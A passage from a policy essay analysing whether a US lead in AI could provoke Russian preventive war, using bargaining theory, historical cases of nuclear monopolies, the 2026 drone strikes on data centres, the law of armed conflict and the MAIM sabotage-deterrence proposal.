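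Clearing up uncertainty would not remove this motive. Powell gives the example of Britain, where officials in 1938 were unsure how much Hitler wanted. By August 1939 they had a much clearer idea, and that made them more willing to fight, because they had concluded that no concession they could accept would satisfy him.

Powell finds the same mechanism behind pre-emptive attacks. As Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) summarise his argument, when striking first brings a big advantage, a state that holds back lets that advantage pass to its opponent, which amounts to a large and rapid shift in power. He also finds the mechanism in bargaining over things that affect later bargains. For example, if Russia demanded American model weights in exchange for calm, handing them over would strengthen Russia for its next demand.

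Patell and Guest give two reasons why AI makes promises of restraint harder to believe. The first is that a government may become vastly more powerful after making a promise, so a financial penalty that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI has multiplied. The second is that intentions can change, because a new president may take office or the prospect of dominance may tempt the current one.

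A president could make a public pledge that would be embarrassing to break. But Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Other governments normally punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a dominant United States might not need their cooperation.

Russia has its own reasons for suspicion. Its leaders have said for years that Western governments broke a promise not to expand NATO, while those governments deny making one. Katzke and Futerman also point to an essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that democracies could use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991". Many Americans remember 1991 for the peaceful end of the Cold War, but in Moscow it is remembered as the year the Soviet state collapsed.

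### When war looks better than waiting

To write the argument as a formula, suppose two states divide something worth 1 each year. The declining state would win a war with probability p1 if it fought now, and with the lower probability p2 from next year onwards. The winner takes everything from then on. War reduces the declining state's payoff by cD a year and the rising state's by cR a year. The weight on the future, d, is between 0 and 1. If d is 0.9, a benefit next year counts for nine-tenths of the same benefit today.

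If the declining state fights now, it can expect p1 − cD a year on average.

If it waits, the most it can get this year is everything, which is 1. Next year the rising state could fight and expect 1 − p2 − cR a year, so it will never accept less than that. At most, p2 + cR is left for the declining state in every later year, whatever the rising state promised earlier. In an average that discounts the future by d, the first year has a weight of 1 − d and all later years together have a weight of d. The declining state therefore attacks if

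p1 − cD > (1 − d) + d(p2 + cR)

The table sets cR at 0.05 and d at 0.9 throughout.

| Situation | p1 | p2 | cD | Value of fighting now | Most that waiting can bring | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift, cheap war | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.235 | Attack |
| Large shift, costly war | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.235 | Wait |
| Small shift, cheap war | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | Wait |
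| Poor chance even now | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.235 | Wait |

If the shift is large and the declining state has a 60% chance of winning, it attacks if war costs it less than 0.365 a year. For a very patient state, with d close to 1, the condition reduces to p1 − p2 > cD + cR, which means the state attacks if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than the two sides' combined costs of war.

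This matches Powell's general condition that bargaining fails when the shift in power exceeds what both sides save by not fighting. In his own example, war destroys a share of the prize instead of causing a fixed loss each year. With the probabilities in the table's first row, the state that is falling behind attacks in his version only if war would destroy less than about 29% of the prize. A nuclear war between the United States and Russia would destroy far more than that, so in both versions Russia should not deliberately start one over AI.

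A state that is falling behind might strike first if its planners expect the conflict to stay small. Katzke and Futerman argue that American nuclear retaliation would not be certain, because the United States would also want to avoid a nuclear war. An adversary might therefore use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons against AI infrastructure, preferring that risk to permanent insecurity. They note that Russian military planners have recently discussed limited nuclear strikes.

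A small attack would lower cD, but it would also achieve less than the formula assumes. In the model, the winner keeps everything permanently, whereas an attack on data centres would mainly delay American developers. If they recovered within two years, Russia would have protected at most 19% of the value the formula assigns to victory, because with d at 0.9 the next two years carry only that share of the future's total weight. Russia would then also face an angry United States.

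Powell leaves out uncertainty to isolate the commitment problem, so both sides in his model know the odds of winning and when power will shift. Real leaders would have to guess at both. His basic model of preventive war also treats the shift as caused by outside forces, so the rising state cannot slow down to reassure its rival, whereas the United States could. The model includes no third country that might attack or catch up, which is a serious omission because China is much stronger than Russia in AI.

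Leventoğlu and Slantchev criticise theories of this kind for failing to explain peace as well as war. If war starts because states cannot trust each other's promises, it is unclear why the fighting should stop before one state is destroyed. Monteiro and Debs (2018) object in *An Economic Theory of War* that the models of Fearon and Powell predict that rising states will keep the peace while their power grows, although Germany and Japan went to war when they were weak and rising. A growing lead in AI therefore does not guarantee that the United States will be patient.

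The formula also assumes that a rival's success harms only one side. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends game theory models of the race between states to include risks to the whole system, such as misuse and AI that does not follow human intentions. It finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation, because each government then has its own reason to slow the spread of the technology.

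### Do the conditions hold for Russia or the United States?

The case for a Russian preventive attack needs five premises:

1. American AI will shift power against Russia by a large amount.
2. Russian leaders can see the shift coming in time to act.
3. The shift will last.
4. No bargain could protect Russia from its effects.
5. Force could stop the shift at a price Russia would pay.

A mirror-image argument would have the United States attacking Russia's AI.

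The shift would have to endanger Russia's survival, not just its exports or prestige. A secure nuclear arsenal limits what Washington can force Russia to accept, so in the formula p2 stays close to p1 however rich the United States becomes. Present AI does not threaten that arsenal, and steady progress probably will not, but a sudden leap to superintelligence might. The United States faces no comparable danger, because Russia could take the lead only with stolen model weights and far more chips than it has.

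The shift is hard to see. Russian satellites can photograph data centres, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. They also expect leaders who have never dealt with superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, which lowers the risk of preventive war. The risk would rise if a rival's leading systems were obviously improving themselves rapidly. Putin's November speech suggests that Moscow is not yet thinking about AI in those terms.

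According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty could make the pressure to act especially strong, but it could also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing they don't know. In the volume that includes Fearon's chapter on nuclear weapons, Kreps and colleagues likewise debate whether the ambiguous years before AGI are more dangerous than the race itself. More American secrecy would therefore not reliably calm Moscow. Washington can judge Russian AI more easily because it involves so little computing power.

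A rival that expects to catch up has less reason to attack. Patell and Guest point out that American restraint would then need to last only until the strategic situation changed. Russian officials claim that Russia is at most a year behind, and Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would make any lead short-lived. Russia might also expect China to end an American monopoly, though Russia would then depend on China. But a pessimist in the Kremlin could answer that Russia cannot train a frontier model of its own and that the gap in chips is growing.

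Bargaining may be more useful than the theory implies, because Russia would be unsure how much danger it faced. Patell and Guest list three things an adversary might doubt: that AI can bring a decisive strategic advantage at all, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use the advantage to destroy other states. Suppose Russia gave each an even chance of being true, assuming the ones before it were true. The probability of all three would be one in eight. An American assurance that halved the last probability, to one in four, would reduce the total to one in 16. That might be enough to prevent an attack even if Russia still did not fully trust the United States.

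Advocates of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence by sabotage, put little trust in such assurances. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects their reliance on threats of preventive war and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. The US government also doubts Russian promises because Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023.

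Russia would find it very hard to stop American AI by force. The computing is spread over many large sites, and a model's owner can copy its weights between them in advance. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. That reasoning rests on nuclear weapons, so it applies to Russia too, although Russia has less trade with the United States to lose than China does. Rendall and colleagues also mention the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war to avoid a strategic setback.

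American planners could make an attack even less useful by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, as Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. This would lower Russia's chance of success today (p1 in the formula).

The United States could quickly destroy most of Russia's known AI computing, since drones have already reached Yandex's data centres, but it has almost no motive to do so. Russia may have a motive to strike first, but it has poor means of doing so.

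The five premises are not independent, so the chance that all of them hold for Russia is higher than multiplying their separate probabilities would suggest. If each had an even chance, multiplying would give about 3%. But a Russian leader who became convinced that the United States was months from superintelligence would probably also believe that the shift was large, permanent and beyond negotiation. Only an attack's poor chance of success would then hold him back, and a military adviser might overestimate that chance.

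### RAND's study of preventive attack

The most direct study of the question is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND. Burdette and Demelash assume rapid progress towards AGI and examine what its political effects would be. The final version is titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

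The framework, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI, has four variables: the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, the effectiveness of the available preventive measures, the cost of those measures, and how far leaders believe that conflict with the rival is inevitable. The formula covers the first three but has no term for a belief that war will come anyway. A leader who holds that belief compares war now with war later, and so has much less to lose by attacking.

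Burdette and Demelash apply the framework to three scenarios in which the pressure might lead to war, and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. According to the passage in Import AI, it is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. The study is theoretical and concerns a technology nobody has yet used in war, so "low" is an informed judgement rather than a measured rate.

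Some researchers find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A state with a monopoly begins to lose relative power once others start to catch up. It also knows from experience what the technology can do, whereas states without it have to guess.

This finding implies that the United States is more likely than Russia to attack once AGI exists. The main US target would probably be China, the only other country with a large AI industry. Russia would become a target mainly if it obtained a stolen or Chinese model and enough chips to run it. Even then, attacking Russia would be extremely dangerous because of its nuclear arsenal.

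Import AI concludes from the study that explaining the power of AGI to leaders might help them prepare for it, but that leaders who believe the explanation are also more likely to consider attacking. The same applies when Russian officials read American companies' public claims that they are about to build superintelligence.

Burdette and three RAND colleagues later listed preventive war as one of six ways AI might contribute to a war. According to RAND's summary of the article, they think none of the six is likely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight limit mistakes. The point about nuclear weapons applies fully to Russia, but the point about institutions applies less well because New START and its inspections have ended.

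Russia's record is mixed evidence on whether it would strike first if it were falling behind. The political scientist Bradley Smith examined its 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a commitment problem, and Putin argued at the time that Ukraine would become more dangerous if Russia waited. If that reasoning drove the invasion, the Kremlin is more willing than most governments to act preventively. But Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, and Russia has so far avoided attacking the NATO countries that supply Ukraine.

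### The Soviet bomb, 1945–50

The United States once faced a shift in power at least as clear as the one Russia might fear. It had a monopoly on atomic weapons until 1949, and its officials knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build its own.

Some Americans wanted to strike first. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in January 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy the capacity of any country outside its alliances that began making atomic weapons. In August 1950, after the first Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly favoured starting a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Days later the head of the Air War College, Orvil Anderson, told a reporter that he could break up Russia's atomic bases in a week if ordered to.

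The White House disowned Matthews's speech, and the Air Force suspended Anderson. In a radio address on 1 September 1950, President Truman called preventive war "the weapon of dictators".

Bargaining had already failed, for reasons that fit the theory. In the 1946 Baruch Plan, Washington proposed international control of atomic energy and offered to give up its bombs once the controls were working. Moscow refused, partly because it would have had to accept inspections first and trust the Americans to disarm later.

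The United States nevertheless lacked the means to win quickly. It had about 13 atomic bombs in 1947 and 50 in 1948. A committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon reported in May 1949 that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40% but would not by itself force a surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have occupied much of Western Europe. NSC-68, the strategy paper that Truman's advisers completed in April 1950, reached a similar conclusion and added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

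American intelligence also misjudged when the Soviet Union would get its first atomic bomb. In July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most probable date, but the Soviets tested one the following month. If Truman had relied on that estimate to attack at the last safe moment, he would have been years too late.

Truman's decision not to attack fits the formula, since the war would have been costly and its success doubtful. But he also objected on moral grounds, and the documents do not show whether he would have attacked if the generals had promised an easy victory.

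### The Chinese bomb, 1963–64

An attack on China's nuclear programme would have been much less dangerous for the United States, because China had no nuclear weapons and could not strike the American mainland. If the danger of retaliation were the main restraint, Washington should have been more willing to attack.

President Kennedy took the idea seriously enough to consult Moscow. In July 1963, when Averell Harriman was there to negotiate the treaty that banned most nuclear tests, Kennedy instructed him to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme himself or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested, although his relations with Beijing were already openly hostile.

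In April 1964 Robert Johnson of the State Department's Policy Planning Council argued against attacking China's nuclear facilities. He expected a small Chinese arsenal to change the balance of power very little, since China could not use it against the United States without being destroyed. He also doubted that American intelligence had found all the important sites, so even a successful raid might only delay the bomb while doing serious political damage.

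In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather see a Chinese nuclear test than make an unprovoked attack, though they did not rule out acting jointly with Moscow. Later that month McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who seemed to take a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

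American intelligence was wrong again. An estimate in August 1964 had put China's first nuclear test after the end of the year. Analysts had also expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium, so they had misjudged which plants mattered most. American AI would be a harder target for Russia than China's uranium plants were for the United States, because a company can copy its model weights overnight.

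The Chinese case supports the premises about the size of the shift and the usefulness of force better than the Soviet case does, because fear of nuclear retaliation was not a factor. Moscow later faced a similar choice. During border fighting with China in August 1969, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet attack on Chinese nuclear sites. The United States did not encourage an attack, and none took place.

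In all these cases, however, the state considering an attack was much stronger than its target. Russia's position in AI is closer to Japan's in 1941. Monteiro and Debs classify Japan as a weak state that was rising, but after the American oil embargo that summer, Japanese planners expected their navy to run short of fuel within about two years. Japan attacked the United States in December, though several of the planners doubted that it could win a long war. But unlike Japan, Russia would have to fear nuclear retaliation, and it is short of chips, which its army needs far less urgently than a navy needs oil.

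## Stealing, sabotaging and destroying AI systems

A government that feared a rival's lead in AI could act on that fear without starting an open war. It could copy the rival's model weights, seize equipment or people, secretly sabotage systems, or destroy them with missiles or drones. Discussions of AI and security often fail to distinguish these acts, although they have very different effects on the victim and on the risk of escalation.

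### Four ways to act against a rival's AI

| Act | What the attacker gains | What the victim loses | Visibility | Likely duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying model weights | A working model | Exclusive use of that model | Low; the victim may never notice | Until newer models overtake it |
| Seizing equipment or people | Chips or expertise | The same chips or expertise | High | Years |
| Covert sabotage | Time | Time, and trust in its own systems | Low at first | Weeks or months |
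| Kinetic destruction | Time | Buildings, chips, services and uncopied data | Immediate | Months to years |

The durations are rough judgements, since governments have little experience of attacking AI systems.

If Russia stole a copy of the weights of the best American model, the American company would still have the original and could go on running it, selling access to it and training its successor. Theft can therefore narrow a gap, but it does not stop a rival. Soviet espionage in the 1940s likewise ended the American nuclear monopoly sooner but left the United States with all its bombs. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed on the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme a year or two.

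Stolen weights would also be useful only for a limited time. If Russia is nine months behind, as Sberbank claims, the theft would save its developers about nine months at most, because they would match the stolen model by then anyway. It would save more if the true lag is longer, or if the stolen model helped Russian researchers work faster. Stolen research methods might stay useful for longer, but Russia would still need chips to train anything with them.

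Russia would also need chips to run the stolen model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia A100 has at most 80 gigabytes of memory, so one running copy would need at least 13 of these chips, or in practice two standard servers with eight each. Russia's four listed supercomputers have an estimated 4,600 A100s between them and could run fewer than 300 copies if they did nothing else. That might be enough for an intelligence agency, since each copy can handle many requests at once, but it is tiny by American standards.

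A successful theft could make a Russian attack less likely, because a state with its own copy has less reason to destroy the original. The danger arises if the company discovers the intruder, because someone who can copy a file may also be able to alter or delete it, and the company cannot be sure that spying was the only aim.

Physical seizure deprives the owner of whatever the attacker takes. Russia could not seize chips on American soil without invading, but American companies keep some chips in countries that are easier to reach. Governments can often recruit people by offering them better jobs rather than taking them by force.

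Covert sabotage delays the victim, who may at first mistake it for an ordinary fault. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer program that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel. It probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them, and its stock of enriched uranium continued to grow. Sabotaging an AI developer might cause a longer delay if the company could no longer trust its models and had to check every one the attacker could have reached. Some strategists want to use the threat of such sabotage as a deterrent.

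A cyberattack can also be openly destructive. Asia Times (2026) mentions that Ukrainian hackers wiped data at a Russian data centre with military links in 2024. But only a kinetic attack reliably destroys large numbers of chips, and even that leaves the model intact if its owner keeps a copy of the weights elsewhere.

### Uranium and scientists in Germany, 1945

At the end of the Second World War, the United States used seizure and bombing to keep nuclear technology from the Soviet Union, then its ally.

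The Alsos mission was an American intelligence unit that followed the Allied armies through Europe to find out how close Germany was to an atomic bomb. In November 1944 its scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, read captured papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany was nowhere near one. The mission carried on, partly because General Groves wanted to keep German materials and scientists out of Soviet hands.

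In April 1945 an Anglo-American team went to Stassfurt, in the planned Soviet occupation zone, and took away about 1,100 tons of uranium ore. Further south, in an area French troops were about to occupy, the Alsos mission found Germany's experimental reactor in a cave at Haigerloch and removed its uranium. The mission also rounded up leading physicists. Britain held ten German scientists, including Werner Heisenberg and Otto Hahn, in a country house near Cambridge until January 1946.

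The Auergesellschaft company had a plant at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, that processed uranium into metal. Groves could not get a team there before the Red Army arrived, so at his request 612 American bombers dropped almost 1,700 tons of bombs on the plant on 15 March 1945. Other American bombers attacked the German army headquarters at Zossen that day, which helped to disguise the purpose of the Oranienburg raid.

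Soviet officials soon realised that the raid had been aimed at them, according to a later account by Nikolaus Riehl, who had directed uranium production for Auergesellschaft. Riehl went on to make uranium metal for the Soviet bomb programme. A Soviet search team also found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide elsewhere in Germany. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, reportedly said this had saved about a year.

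Uranium was the Soviet programme's main shortage in 1945, so removing the Stassfurt ore probably harmed it more than bombing one factory did. AI chips are more like that ore than model weights are, because a developer cannot replace lost chips by copying them. The precedent is otherwise limited, because American forces were already fighting in Germany, they attacked nothing on Soviet soil, and neither government yet had a nuclear weapon.

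### Iran's strikes on Amazon

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The next day, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates that belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone came down near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. *Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes the strikes as the first documented deliberate attack on commercial data centres of this kind in a military operation.

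AWS reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting after Iranian strikes on its data centres, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Banking and delivery apps stopped working for people in the Emirates. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, says further attacks in March and April caused additional damage in Bahrain.

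To guard against accidents, Amazon divides each of its regions into at least three zones, all within 100 kilometres of each other, and a data centre can normally take over from a neighbour in the same zone. Mike Chapple, an IT professor, told AP that losing one site should hardly matter, but that losing several in a zone could leave too little capacity for the work. The distance between zones helps against a fire or a flood, but much less against an enemy who can send drones to all of them.

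Six months later, on 15 September, Amazon announced that it could not recover data that customers had stored only in its Bahrain region or in one of its zones in the Emirates, as Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. It was still trying to restore two other zones in the Emirates. BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE* adds that customers in Bahrain will have to wait until early 2027 for more news.

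Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had hit the Bahrain site because Amazon supports the US military. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* suggests broader aims, such as hurting America's Gulf allies and using up their air defences. Amazon sells cloud services to the Pentagon, but there is no public evidence that the US military used these buildings or that the strikes slowed its operations.

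Iran's Tasnim news agency then listed about 30 other sites linked to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other American companies as legitimate targets. American and Israeli forces may also have struck at least two data centres in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guards, but the evidence is second-hand, from civil society groups' reports relayed by SMEX.

### Russia and Ukraine

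Russia began a campaign against Ukrainian data centres in mid-September 2026. It had already hit a Ukrainian government data centre with a cruise missile in 2022, according to Microsoft, but both sides had mostly left commercial sites alone. The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* (2026) quotes a pro-war Russian blogger who considered data centres an informal red line until Putin decided to cross it.

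On 23 September, a Russian strike damaged a Kyiv data centre that housed equipment for the internet provider UTELS, disrupting internet service for about 100,000 households. Two days later Russia hit a data centre belonging to Datagroup, which kept its services going from backup sites. On 26 September it hit another, belonging to Cosmonova, which had to shut down, taking several television channels off the air.

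Russia's Defence Ministry said that the data centres processed intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) recounts that the ministry posted a picture of a drone captioned "Digital detox" the next day. The strikes have continued. Sputnik's *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026) counts six strikes on five data centres in October, based on the ministry's reports, and the ministry announced another, in Dnipro, on 2 December. The ministry's claims about military use may be true of some sites, but they come from the attacker.

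Ukraine retaliated in October with drone strikes on five Russian sites.

| Date | Site | Owner | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Yandex | Complete shutdown |
| 9 October | Kaluga | Yandex | Several modules out of action |
| 11 October | Vladimir | Yandex | Complete shutdown |
| 14 October | Balakovo, Saratov region | Sberbank | Site under construction; bank reported normal service |
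| 18 October | Leningrad region | VK, a social media company | Company reported normal service; users reported faults |

The strikes on Yandex's data centres disrupted payments, taxis, online shops and food delivery, and some courts had to postpone hearings. Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six data centres, according to The Siasat Daily, but it lost all or part of three in four days. The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) estimates that the sites hit in October held about 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity.

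Yandex restored its services much faster than its buildings. Its key cloud services were back by 23 October. Its engineers opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, which normally takes months, according to Vedomosti. The company told customers that normal operation had resumed on 19 November, six weeks after the first strike, Kommersant reported. Full repairs could take up to six months.

Yandex could not recover 2.84% of its cloud customers' data because the equipment was too badly damaged and the affected customers had no backups on the platform, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). The company also withdrew its financial forecast for 2026. On 2 November Putin ordered commercial data centres to reserve a tenth of their capacity for services on an official list, to keep them available during attacks and internet shutdowns.

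Ukraine's stated motive was to mirror the Russian attacks. A senior official familiar with the operation told Politico that Ukraine wanted to show Russia that two could play this game, according to Antena 3. President Zelensky said, "We always respond in kind." Ukraine also aimed to disrupt Russian military planning and communications. Harm to Russian AI looks more like a by-product than the purpose, although some press coverage described the strikes as an attack on Russia's AI ambitions.

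Samuel Bendett, a specialist in Russian military technology, told the Kyiv Independent that the strikes would set back Russian AI development significantly. Russia's military AI programmes are traditionally separate from commercial ones, but they use some of the same computing resources, advanced chips and civilian specialists.

### What happened to the supercomputers

The Sasovo data centre housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers, including Chervonenkis. Satellite images suggested serious damage to the company's sites. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet freedom group, doubted that much of the equipment could have survived, because soot from a fire damages electronics.

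Yandex's statement of 26 October is the only evidence that all three machines survived, and the company has investors and customers to reassure. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) quotes Yandex as saying the machines would resume training language models "once brought back online".

The claim is consistent with the satellite images, because a drone can wreck a building's power or cooling and leave the computing halls intact. But Yandex has not said where it moved the machines or how many of their chips still work.

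Three drone attacks took most of Russia's known supercomputing capacity for AI out of use for weeks. The three machines contain an estimated four-fifths of the AI chips in Russia's listed supercomputers. Russia has lost some months of training on them even if they survived, and if they were destroyed, sanctions and a worldwide shortage of advanced chips would make them very hard to replace.

### Would American data centres be as vulnerable?

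A large data centre is an easy target once a drone reaches it. It is too big to hide, and even a light load of explosives can do lasting damage to servers, power supplies or cooling. Its guards and fences are there to stop intruders, and UNIDIR considers physical defence against military attack extremely expensive.

Russia made itself more vulnerable by requiring companies to keep data inside the country. A former head of Yandex's Ukrainian business estimates that about 80% of Russian data centres are in or around Moscow, within range of Ukrainian drones. Ukraine's network is more dispersed, and its government keeps critical data on servers in allied European states. Bendett thinks Russia would have to hit about a hundred sites continuously to knock Ukraine offline.

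Most American data centres are thousands of kilometres from Russia, far beyond the range of the drones in these attacks. Russia could try to smuggle drones in, as Ukraine did in June 2025 when it launched them from trucks against Russian bomber bases. It could also fire long-range missiles, but American officers would then have to consider whether the missiles were nuclear. American owners could replace lost chips more easily than Yandex can, because no sanctions stop them from buying more.

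American AI projects abroad are more exposed. OpenAI and its partners plan a 5-gigawatt campus in the Emirates, Stargate UAE, with about 80 times the design capacity of Yandex's largest data centre, in Kaluga. BolNews, citing Reuters, reports that after the Iranian strikes the Emirates began to consider spreading the project over several sites, putting some of it underground and protecting it with interceptors.

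An attacker has to consider how the other side would respond, as well as whether the target is vulnerable. The attacks of 2026 are weak evidence of how the United States or Russia would respond to an attack by the other. They all happened during wars in which the two sides were already bombing each other, and none was a direct attack by one nuclear power on another. Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, hit an American company's buildings in the Gulf.

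The Ukrainian strikes are the closest precedent because they hit a nuclear power. Russia did not use nuclear weapons when it lost a tenth of its data-centre capacity. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and could not threaten to disarm Russia with its drones. If American missiles had hit the same buildings, Russian commanders would have had to consider whether their bunkers and launchers were next. Russian officials accuse Western governments of involvement in Ukrainian strikes but have not treated the data-centre strikes as an American attack.

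None of the attackers tried to stop a rival from building a more powerful model, which would be harder than interrupting a cloud service.

### The legal dispute

The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilian objects. A data centre becomes a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action, for example through its present or intended use, and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* sets out this test in detail.

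A data centre that processes military intelligence or runs AI for targeting would qualify as a military objective. A contract between its owner and an army is not enough, because the building itself has to serve the military. Under the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt must treat the building as civilian. Iranian state television said the strikes were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. According to Just Security, the law does not allow an army to bomb a building to find out what it is used for.

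Vincent Boulanin, a researcher on military technology, told Euronews (2026) that the Amazon sites were very probably purely civilian and the strikes therefore unlawful. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) also argues that such attacks risk being indiscriminate. But legal scholars cited by The Intercept (2026) warn that a military can turn commercial cloud services into targets by relying on them. SMEX thinks data centres should not count as lawful targets at all, and wants governments and companies to keep military and civilian computing apart.

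Lawyers disagree most about buildings that serve both soldiers and civilians. According to Just Security, the United States and Israel hold that military use makes the whole building a target, so an attacker need not weigh the loss of the civilian servers inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must count that loss and call off the attack if it would be excessive. The law is also unsettled on whether data is itself a protected object. On the American view, thousands of civilian customers could lose their protection because they share a data centre with one military customer, and the same reasoning would apply to American data centres in a war with Russia.

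The same test applies to Russia and Ukraine, both parties to the treaty that contains it. Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI, a British defence institute, told Politico that the Ukrainian strikes probably broke the law. Kubo Mačák, a specialist in the law of war, said that storing military secrets or running military AI might make a data centre a lawful target, but that hosting propaganda bots would not. The Sberbank site was unfinished, so Ukraine would have to justify that strike by the site's intended military use. Neither government has published enough evidence to show whether any of the sites was a lawful target.

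A strike meant to prevent a future lead in AI would be even harder to justify. Just Security notes that an attack is unlawful if it offers only a potential or indeterminate advantage, and that a data centre does not remain a target just because someone once trained a military model there. Intended military use can make a site a lawful target, but a guess about what a civilian model might make possible in five years probably would not.

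In peacetime, the first rule to apply would be the UN Charter's ban on the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Many lawyers accept self-defence against an imminent armed attack, but fear of a rival's future AI falls far short of that. Espionage is less clearly illegal, since international law has no general ban on it. Governments that catch spies usually respond with expulsions, prosecutions or sanctions.

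## Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

A government that can sabotage a rival's AI may gain more by threatening to do it than by doing it. If the United States expected China or Russia to disable any project that came close to superintelligence, it might decide not to start one, and no sabotage would be needed.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the best-known version of this idea. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in the March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, MAIM is probably the most widely discussed account of the danger and of what to do about it.

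### What MAIM proposes

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even defeat nuclear deterrence. They think other powers would foresee this and sabotage the project before it succeeded.

The main worry in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. A lead of a few months could then grow into an enormous one. The developer might also lose control of the resulting systems, so even its allies would have reason to be alarmed.

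A rival could begin by spying, then secretly tamper with the project, openly attack its computers or power supply, and finally fire missiles at the data centres. The paper recommends that governments discuss in advance which acts would provoke which response. It also favours inspections, and data centres in remote places where a strike would kill fewer people. It advises states against protecting their AI so heavily that rivals see the protection itself as a drastic escalation.

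The paper presents MAIM as a description of the position the leading AI powers are already in. It says "some leaders may contemplate" kinetic attacks on data centres if milder measures fail, according to a passage quoted by a commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), a LessWrong forum post about the paper. The commenter complained that the paper's authors kept presenting what they wanted to happen as inevitable.

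That complaint is fair. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* only expected MAIM to "become the default regime", and it told Washington what it "must make clear" to rivals. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, found it unclear whether the paper was predicting sabotage or recommending it, and a defender of the paper conceded in a reply that it could have been clearer. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja later defended the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), whose title is plainly a recommendation. They argue that sabotage threats will arise anyway and that governments should organise them.

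Nobody in this debate is calling for an attack on today's data centres. But a threat deters only if the target believes it, so a government that adopted MAIM would have to prepare attacks and let its rivals know it had done so.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

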